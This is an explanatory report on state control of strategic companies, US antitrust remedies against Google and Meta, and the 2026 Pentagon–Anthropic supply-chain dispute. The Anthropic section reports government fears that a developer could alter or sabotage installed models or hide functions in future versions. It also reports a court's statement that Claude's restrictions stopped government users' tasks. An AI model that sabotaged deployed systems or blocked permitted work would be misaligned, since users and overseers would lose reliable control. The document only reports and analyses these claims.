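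The British government sold its shares in BP while it still cared who controlled the company. Within three months, Kuwait's state investment office owned 18% of BP. The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, wrote to the Foreign Secretary that a foreign takeover would be against the national interest and that the government's old rights over the company had protected it from one. Kuwait's holding soon passed 20%, and later in 1988 Britain used merger law to force Kuwait to cut it to 9.9%.

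### Aircraft patents and telephones in wartime

As the United States prepared to enter the First World War, two companies held the most important aircraft patents. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aircraft in flight, and Curtiss owned several others. Manufacturers feared lawsuits and high royalties. In March 1917 Congress set aside $1 million to buy the basic patents or seize them for a fair price through condemnation.

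The government did not have to use the money. In July the manufacturers formed a pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, in which members could use one another's patents. A member paid $200 for each aircraft it built, of which Wright-Martin received $135 and Curtiss $40, up to a limit of $2 million each. Some historians doubt that the patents had held back production and think the government mainly wanted them cheaply. The Wright patent expired in 1923, but the pool continued until a consent decree dissolved it in 1975. The Justice Department had objected that members who shared their inventions had less reason to compete in research.

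The government controlled the telephones for a much shorter time. In July 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, Congress let the president take over telephone and telegraph lines until the peace. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long favoured public ownership, took charge of them in August, but AT&T's managers still ran the Bell System. Under an October contract, the government covered interest and dividends and let AT&T keep collecting 4.5% of its local companies' revenue.

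Burleson raised long-distance rates and introduced charges for connecting a new telephone. State regulators objected, but the Supreme Court sided with the federal government in June 1919. Congress had little wish to continue federal control, and AT&T and the other companies got their lines back at the end of July, after one year. The law returning the lines kept the higher rates in force for up to four more months, which gave the companies time to ask state regulators to keep them.

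### Atomic energy

The US government, not a private firm, held the American lead in nuclear technology. It had paid for the technology during the Second World War, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had built and run plants under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the technology under government control. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act banned patents on nuclear weapons and on making their materials, and provided compensation to inventors who already held such patents. It also made nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory.

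Contractors still did most of the work, but they lost the right to own the results or sell them to others. The law also cut off Britain, a wartime partner. It did not preserve the lead for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by spies who had sent out designs before the Act passed, and Britain tested its own in 1952.

By 1954 other countries were planning nuclear power stations, and American companies wanted to build them. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private firms own reactors under federal licence. Congress worried that the wartime contractors had a head start, so for the first five years the Atomic Energy Commission could order the owner of an important civilian patent to license it to others. Private firms could own nuclear fuel from 1964, and the government sold its uranium-enrichment business in 1998. Weapons remain a federal monopoly, and the secrecy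 rule is still law.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

China acted against Ant Group within days. Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. Banks and other partners supplied about 98% of the money for the consumer loans, so Ant earned fees while others carried most of the risk. It planned the largest share sale ever for November 2020, to raise about $34 billion.

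On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who also controlled Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund more of their own loans. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing. Regulators had been worried about Ant's lending before the speech, so they had a financial as well as a political reason to act. The timing suggests the speech influenced the decision, though it is unclear how much.

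In December the competition authority began investigating Alibaba for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), whereas the American case against IBM took six years to reach trial. Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court.

Regulators also told Ant to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. In July the authorities fined the company about $1 billion and said most of its problems were fixed. A share buyback that month valued Ant at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. A state-backed fund also took a 1% stake, of the kind known as a golden share, in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Neither company became state property, and shareholders received no compensation.

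Chinese regulators could act this quickly because they had powers that few other governments have. They could halt the sale, rewrite the rules and negotiate a new structure for the company without persuading a judge. The same freedom made it hard for outsiders to tell when the campaign would end.

### Which controls lasted

| Control | How long it lasted | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
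| British telegraphs | 1870–1984 | Sale of British Telecom | Regulation |
| British telephones | 1912–1984 | Sale of British Telecom | Regulation |
| Anglo-Persian stake | 1914–1987 | Share sales | Merger law, used against Kuwait in 1988 |
| Aircraft patent pool | 1917–1975 | Antitrust decree | Nothing |
| American telephones | 1918–1919 | Act of Congress | Higher rates for a time |
| RCA's ties to GE and Westinghouse | 1919–1932 | Antitrust decree | Shared patents until 1958, and limits on foreign owners |
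| American nuclear monopoly | 1946–1954 for reactors | New Atomic Energy Act | Federal control of weapons and secrets |
| Campaign against Ant | 2020–2023 | Regulators' announcement | Central bank supervision |

Of the states that fully gave up control, the United States did so fastest, with its telephones. The 1918 resolution had tied control to the war, and the private owners were still in place. State control lasted far longer where the government had bought the firms. After Britain bought out the telegraph companies, no owner was waiting to take them back, and the staff and users could vote.

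Controls also outlived the reasons for them. The aircraft pool continued for 52 years after the Wright patent expired. In radio, the rule against foreign owners outlasted the company it was written for. The Radio Act of 1927 limited foreign owners to one-fifth of voting shares, and a version of that limit still applies to American broadcasters.

The security controls that became permanent were narrower than the original ones. After eight years, the United States gave up its monopoly on reactors but kept its monopoly on weapons. Britain held its BP shares for 73 years, then gave them up while keeping the power to block an unwelcome buyer. In both cases, officials found that they could protect what they cared about without owning the whole business.

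### Whether state stakes bring stagnation

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in 2026 against proposals for federal stakes in AI companies, saying that government ownership of important technology companies reliably brings stagnation, cronyism and competitive decline. It said a state-backed company has less reason to take risks or replace its own products, and more reason to cultivate politicians. It also argued that even a small stake lets officials interfere and makes the government both shareholder and regulator. A companion piece adds that officials would pick winners and could influence what AI systems tell people.

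Several examples come from Europe. Deutsche Telekom, still partly state-owned, protected its copper network while other countries built faster broadband. France and Germany fought over which country's workers would lose jobs when the Airbus A380 ran two years late. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal on voting rights that Renault's board supported.

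These examples show interference more clearly than stagnation. The Renault dispute was over votes and did not concern the company's cars. R Street concedes that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing, as the governments intended. Many countries with private telephone companies also had slow broadband, so Germany alone can't establish that the state's shares were to blame. R Street also cites broader evidence from OECD research, which found chronic underperformance among state-owned companies in dozens of countries. But governments often own companies that private investors have abandoned, or give state-owned companies unprofitable duties.

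The British telegraphs fit the argument about interference well, but BP does not. Members of Parliament set telegram prices and took up individual employees' complaints, whereas the government largely left BP's directors to run the company. The form of ownership may explain the difference, since the telegraphs were part of a government department, while BP had private shareholders, foreign competitors and a written promise about the veto. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

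A golden share can do harm even if the government never uses it. In 1988 the directors of Britoil, a privatised oil company, told the Treasury that the government's special share had discouraged bidders and perhaps lowered the share price. They asked ministers to announce an end date for the special share. The harm is more direct in R Street's most recent example, in which the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

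A government can favour a firm without owning any of it. The Navy had no stake in RCA, yet it helped the company against foreign competitors and urged the patent agreements that shut out domestic ones. In 1921 Hooper, on the State Department's instructions, helped persuade French officials to deal with RCA. If the federal government had owned shares, it might have had more power to make RCA sell its tubes, or less reason to sue in 1930.

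The wartime telephone case gives some support to R Street's worry about speech, because Burleson, who ran the telephone system in 1918, also barred antiwar newspapers from the mail. His power to bar them came from the Espionage Act and his control of the Post Office, not from his control of the telephones.

A legal monopoly seems to have carried a greater risk of stagnation than a state shareholding. The Post Office could hold back the telephone because it had the exclusive right to carry messages. Until 1884 it confined each telephone company's service to within four or five miles of a town centre. BP had no such right and had to find oil to stay in business. In 1970, when the state owned nearly half of it, BP discovered the Forties field, the first large oil field in British waters.

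## What courts ordered against Google and Meta

Chinese regulators could stop Ant's share sale without going to court. American competition authorities usually have to persuade a judge that a company broke the law, and then that the remedy fits. Since 2024 they have persuaded judges that Google broke the law in two cases, but failed to do so in a case against Meta. They have not obtained a break-up in any of the three.

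### The test for illegal monopolisation

A monopoly won by skill is lawful, so under Section 2 of the Sherman Act the government must define a market, show that the firm has monopoly power in it, and show that the firm gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, which means blocking rivals instead of outdoing them.

The government need not prove that rivals would have caught up if the firm had behaved lawfully. In the Microsoft case, the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that nobody can reconstruct the market that would have existed without the conduct. The government only had to show that the conduct looked capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The same showing also justifies an order to stop the conduct. But a court that wants to break up the firm needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the firm's power.

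Suppose a developer's AI systems make its research twice as fast as anyone else's, and it keeps the resulting models for itself. It has not blocked anyone, so the government would have no case under Section 2, however large the lead. The developer would probably not have to help its competitors either, because American courts rarely make a firm deal with a rival. Partly for this reason, Judge Amit Mehta in 2024 rejected a claim that Google's tool for managing ad campaigns should have offered the same features for Microsoft's advertising platform as for Google's own.

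The developer would be in more danger if it also paid chip suppliers not to sell to others. A court could ban those contracts, but to split up the company it would need good evidence that the contracts, and not just the research, explained the company's dominance.

### The search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers. Google paid these companies $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to make its search engine the default on their products. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts were exclusive in practice and that Google had used them to illegally maintain two monopolies, in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

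The contracts covered about half of all American searches. Few people change a default, so competing search engines received too few queries to learn which results users wanted. Their results stayed worse, and they earned too little to outbid Google for the next contract. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to about 89% in 2020.

Mehta decided what to do about this in September 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

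| What the government wanted | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | No |
| Sale of the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years | No |
| Ban on paying for default placement | No, but open to reconsideration |
| End to exclusive contracts | Yes, including contracts for Google's Gemini AI app |
| Sharing of search data with competitors | Yes, but less data than requested, and none about advertising |
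| Supply of search results and text advertisements to competitors | Yes, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens that ask users to choose a search engine | No |
| A term of up to ten years | Six years, with a technical committee to help with enforcement |

About 20% of American searches go through Chrome's default setting. Mehta noted that Google had built Chrome itself and had not used it to impose any illegal restraint. Over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the case covered only the American market. Chrome also relies on Google's computing systems, so a buyer might have ended up with a much worse browser.

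The government had not met the stricter standard of proof for a break-up either. Google's contracts had helped to preserve its monopoly, but so had good search results, steady innovation and a strong brand. After two trials, Mehta could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal conduct to justify a break-up. A developer that led mainly because of its research could use the same reasoning to oppose one, even after a court had found that it broke the law.

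Mehta was more sympathetic to the proposed ban on payments and called the reasons for it sound. But most phone makers would probably have kept Google as the default without being paid, saving Google tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the money could put it out of business. Mehta rejected the ban because he thought it posed too great a risk to companies that had not broken the law and to their customers.

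The data-sharing order covers parts of Google's search index (its database of web pages) and some records of how people use its search engine. Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that handing over new data for years would discourage innovation, because Google could not keep the full benefit of its improvements and competitors could rely on them instead of making their own. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that competitors would still need to stand out and that Google would have to stay ahead of them. Mehta sided mostly with Chipty but reduced the amount of sharing to protect the incentive to invest. The Bell decree of 1956 avoided much of this problem because it made only existing patents free.

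### How chatbots changed the remedy

No witness at the first trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using chatbots.

Mehta responded by extending the order to AI. Google may not use exclusive contracts to spread its Gemini app as it had spread its search engine. AI developers can also apply for the data Google must share. The government's draft had limited access to "qualified competitors" in search and search advertising, and Mehta widened the definition so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. An applicant must meet data-security standards, show that it plans to compete in or with the search and search advertising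 markets, and pose no risk to US national security. The last condition gives the government a way to keep the data from a foreign competitor it distrusts. It had no such way to exclude Japanese copier makers when Xerox had to license its patents to them.

AI was also a reason for restraint. Investors had long avoided search companies but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI developers. Mehta hoped that the AI developers could outbid Google for default placement if they had better products, and he did not want to handicap Google in a highly competitive field.

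This hope was not based on any change in market share. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Microsoft had gained no apparent market share by adding AI to its Bing search engine, and that Google's U.S. searches had increased by 1.5% to 2% since it began putting AI summaries above its results. Mehta wrote that judges are not well suited to predicting the future.

The evidence that AI was competitive came more from technology than from sales. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024, but a Google executive testified that no model ever got far ahead of the others. If one developer did gain a decisive technology lead, a court would have less reason to be cautious and expect the market to correct itself. The government would still have to prove exclusionary conduct.

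### The appeals over search

The court entered its final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed. Google wants the whole case thrown out. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), and that a contract cannot be exclusive if the other company remains free to deal with rivals.

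The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) responds that even a firm with the best product and price may not use contracts to keep others from competing. The brief does not ask for the sale of Chrome. Its only complaint about the remedy is that Mehta refused to ban payments and did not first decide whether competition could recover while they continued. In the government's view, a court should consider harm to Google's partners only when choosing between remedies that would both work.

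The department also draws the opposite conclusion from the rise of AI. It warns that AI products threaten Google's dominance now but may not do so again if Google can use its monopoly profits to hold them back.

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that in early October 2026 both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the government filed its brief.

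The parties disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused federal and state officials of demanding measures that go beyond the order. Behavioural remedies predictably lead to such disputes, since someone has to decide which data Google must share, how often, and with whom.

### The advertising case

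In January 2023, the Justice Department and eight states brought a second case, which concerns the software that fills advertising space on websites. Publishers use a program called an ad server to choose the advertisement for each space. Google's ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). An ad exchange runs the auctions in which advertisers bid for the space. Publishers pay about a fifth of their gross revenue to use Google's exchange, AdX.

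In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together, so that publishers who wanted full use of AdX also had to use DFP. But she did not find that Google had broken the law by buying DoubleClick, the company that created DFP. That weakened the argument for a break-up, because courts have traditionally ordered break-ups where a monopoly arose from mergers or acquisitions.

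On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural remedies the government had proposed, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication. Google does not have to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning advertisement in DFP, or sell the rest of DFP later if competition fails to recover. An expert had estimated that publishing the code would take about two years.

Brinkema's reasons became public two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the judge thought a sale would be too complex and that rules requiring Google to share data and work with competing products would achieve the same result. Brinkema accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and criticised the government for not securing a buyer. Possible buyers had testified, but said they could not commit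 before examining the business. Brinkema also thought AI might threaten the stability and growth of this kind of advertising.

For six years, Google must let DFP work with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and share bidding data with them during the auction. The government had wanted 15 years. Google's most popular tool for buying advertisements may not favour AdX or DFP unless the advertiser's goals require it. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. These rules do not cover DV360, the tool that large advertisers use.

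The Justice Department praised the order but left open an appeal over the break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google is appealing and has asked a New York court to postpone a trial of publishers' claims against it. The publishers oppose the delay.

### Why the government lost against Meta

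The FTC's case against Meta never reached the remedies stage. The agency sued in December 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. It argued that Facebook had protected a monopoly by buying two potential competitors, the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC wanted Meta to give up both, though it had reviewed the purchases earlier and let them go ahead.

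Judge James Boasberg, of the same Washington court as Mehta, ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. Because the FTC had asked for an order against a current or imminent violation, it had to prove that Meta currently had monopoly power, whatever its position in the past.

The result depended on how Boasberg defined the market. The FTC defined it as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. But by 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent much more of that time watching videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also offered.

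Boasberg looked at what people did when they lost access to an app. During a Facebook and Instagram outage in 2021, many went to TikTok and YouTube, and when TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many went to Meta's apps. Meta had also paid for an experiment in which users received money to spend less time on its apps, and they too turned to TikTok and YouTube. With TikTok counted in the market, Meta's share was too small to prove a monopoly.

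The FTC appealed in January 2026. Boasberg had ruled against it without needing to decide whether the purchases were lawful. His ruling shows that a case about old conduct can fail because the market changes before the case is decided. TikTok was already popular in America when the FTC sued, but Facebook and Instagram came to resemble it much more closely while the case was in court.

An AI market could change even more during a lawsuit. If rivals caught up before trial, the government would lose, but it would also have less to fix. A developer with a decisive technology lead could not count on this defence, because its rivals would still be behind.

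### Whether behavioural remedies leave the monopolies standing

The Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges in the Google cases found serious violations but let the company keep the means it had used to commit them. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. He cites a 1961 decision in which the Supreme Court called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy and said that hardship to the defendant was no reason to refuse it. But that case concerned General Motors shares that the chemical company DuPont had bought, and Judge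 Mehta pointed out that selling something a firm acquired illegally is a more natural remedy than selling a product it built.

Montoya adds that setting up the enforcement system will take much of the first year, leaving about five years to end Google's monopoly in advertising technology. The government had also shown that Google adopted new tactics whenever it gave up old ones, and that it had violated remedies in other countries. Brinkema answered that a break-up is not meant to ensure that a company has no incentive to break the law again.

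The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over the same business in September 2025 and, according to PPC Land, concluded that behavioural remedies would not be enough. By January 2026, however, it was asking the industry about Google's offer to change its products instead of selling any.

Selling Chrome would probably not have ended Google's search monopoly. Chipty, the government's own expert, predicted that a sale would move only 7% of the market from Google to its competitors. She expected a ban on payments to move up to 31%, although Mehta found that figure too speculative. This difference may help explain why the government appealed the decision on payments but not the one on Chrome.

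The critics have a stronger argument about advertising, where Google will keep running its exchange while also supplying the software publishers use to choose between exchanges. Bell was in a similar position after 1956, when it still controlled most of the customers for telephone equipment. Google faces stricter rules than Bell did, because it must not discriminate against competing exchanges and a monitor will check that it complies. The success of these rules will depend on how well outsiders can detect small changes in a very fast automated auction.

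Nobody yet knows how well either order will work. Court records are good evidence of what judges ordered and why, and they contain internal documents and sworn testimony that outsiders rarely see. Their predictions about the market are less reliable, because many come from experts hired by one side, and the judges had to choose between competing predictions before anyone could test them.

A study from outside the case, which Mehta discussed, suggests that data sharing may achieve little by itself. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. The study covered only desktop searches, where Bing is already fairly good, so the gain on phones could be larger.

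The start of the remedies will also be hard to date in later studies. Google loosened its contracts with phone makers shortly before the 2025 search hearing. It dropped one of its disputed advertising rules that December, nine months before Brinkema's order. A comparison that starts from either order would miss the effect of these changes.

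## How governments have treated leading AI developers

Officials have already used or threatened many of the tools they would have if one AI developer pulled decisively ahead, though no government has yet faced that situation. In 2026 the Trump administration took three days to go from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban on Anthropic, a leading US AI developer, in a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models. The Justice Department, by contrast, needed nearly five years to get an order in its search case against Google. The administration could move faster against Anthropic because it was acting as a customer.

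### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

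The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Pentagon officials thought that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

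On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, which conflicted with treating Anthropic as too dangerous to use.

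Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing up to six months for those that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February.

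Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with the company, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

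| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
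| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's main technical argument had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that this risk exists with every developer's models, because nobody can fully inspect how they work. The only concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which officials had based mainly on the company's public statements.

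Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had done so without first giving the company a hearing. She also found nothing in the record to show that the government had considered milder measures, and ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to their government work. Lin thought officials' behaviour undermined their claim to fear sabotage. They had considered declaring Claude essential, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

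The appeals court judges disagreed about much of this. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

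The majority also gave little weight to the fact that installed models do not change. The Pentagon has to keep replacing them to stay current, and each replacement gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude does. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had spoken of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in May.

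The judges interpreted differently an incident in which an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it. In the appeals court majority's view, the incident had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

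Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, she thought it covered only deliberate and deceptive acts, and that an open contractual restriction was neither. She predicted that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

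The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They conflict on free speech, because the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin has the better evidence that officials were angry about the publicity, because they said so in writing. But the majority has a point that the Pentagon would have had reason to change suppliers even if Anthropic had refused in private.

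As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while the president's wider ban and the boycott by contractors remain blocked. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

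On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

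### What a president can do without a new law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders when national defence requires it. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

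Hegseth's threat raised the harder question of whether the act can override a developer's limits on how customers use its product. Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions on the military existed only in its contract terms, with nothing in the software to enforce them. An order for Claude without those terms would have required no new technology. But if the Pentagon wanted a model that would do what Claude refuses to do, Anthropic would have to train one and could argue that it was a different product.

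The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A company may also refuse to sell something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that kept its best research systems in-house could try to rely on that exception. But the executive branch wrote these rules and could change them without Congress. Because Hegseth chose the ban instead, the courts did not have to decide how far the act reaches.

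Export controls can limit whom a developer deals with. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the model weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a developer would find them harder to challenge than a procurement ban. These controls can stop a leader from sharing its technology, but they can't force it to share.

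Seizing a company is much harder. In April 1952 President Truman took over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Anthropic used the same principle against Trump's order to the agencies, but Lin held that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power to give the order. Telling agencies what to buy, however, is a much smaller step than taking over a business.

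Congress has authorised some seizures in advance. A 1948 law, still in force, allows the president to take over a plant, in return for fair compensation, if its owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Congress had factories in mind, and it is unclear whether the law would cover a data centre or a set of model weights. The government can also use any patented invention without permission, leaving the owner to sue for payment, but this power would be of little use against a developer whose advantage lies in secrets.

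Taking a developer's trade secrets would be expensive. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for them. Investors value the largest AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress would have to approve spending on that scale. A president who wanted quick control without a new law would therefore have good reason to try compulsory orders, contracts and export licences first.

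### A share of the profits or a say in decisions

Some American politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. The usual model is the chipmaker Intel, in which the federal government agreed to take a stake of almost 10% for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. President Trump discussed stakes in AI companies in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for 50% public ownership, and OpenAI has reportedly offered 5%.

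These percentages are a poor guide to control. The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It gains if Intel's shares rise, but it has almost no more say over which chips Intel makes than before. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a veto but no profits.

OpenAI's structure separates ownership from control. When the company reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, yet only the foundation could appoint the board. A government that held 5% of the shares in such a company would be entitled to 5% of any dividends but might have no influence. With 50% of ordinary voting shares, it could block any decision that needed a majority but would need another shareholder's vote to pass one. If its shares carried no votes, even a 50% stake would bring only a financial return.

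Suppose a developer with a decisive technology lead pays its shareholders $40 billion a year. A 5% stake would bring the Treasury $2 billion and a 50% stake $20 billion. Either would help spread the gains from AI, which may be all that supporters of public stakes want. But the money would not give rivals access to the technology or help officials learn what the company's most advanced systems can do. A government that wanted either of those would also need voting rights, inspection or licences.

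Intel is also an imperfect comparison for a leading AI developer, because it had fallen behind its main competitor, Taiwan's TSMC, in making advanced chips and it needed the money, as Anglo-Persian Oil had in 1914. A developer that is far ahead can usually raise money from private investors, so it has less reason to accept a government's terms unless it wants something else, such as contracts, permits or protection from a stricter law.

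### Commitments and the power to block training

Governments have mostly supervised AI developers by asking for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would let outside experts test new models before release and protect unreleased model weights from theft. The promises took effect at once and needed no vote in Congress, but the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. The Trump White House used the same approach when it announced commitments on 29 September 2026.

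In July 2026 over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a training run that it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

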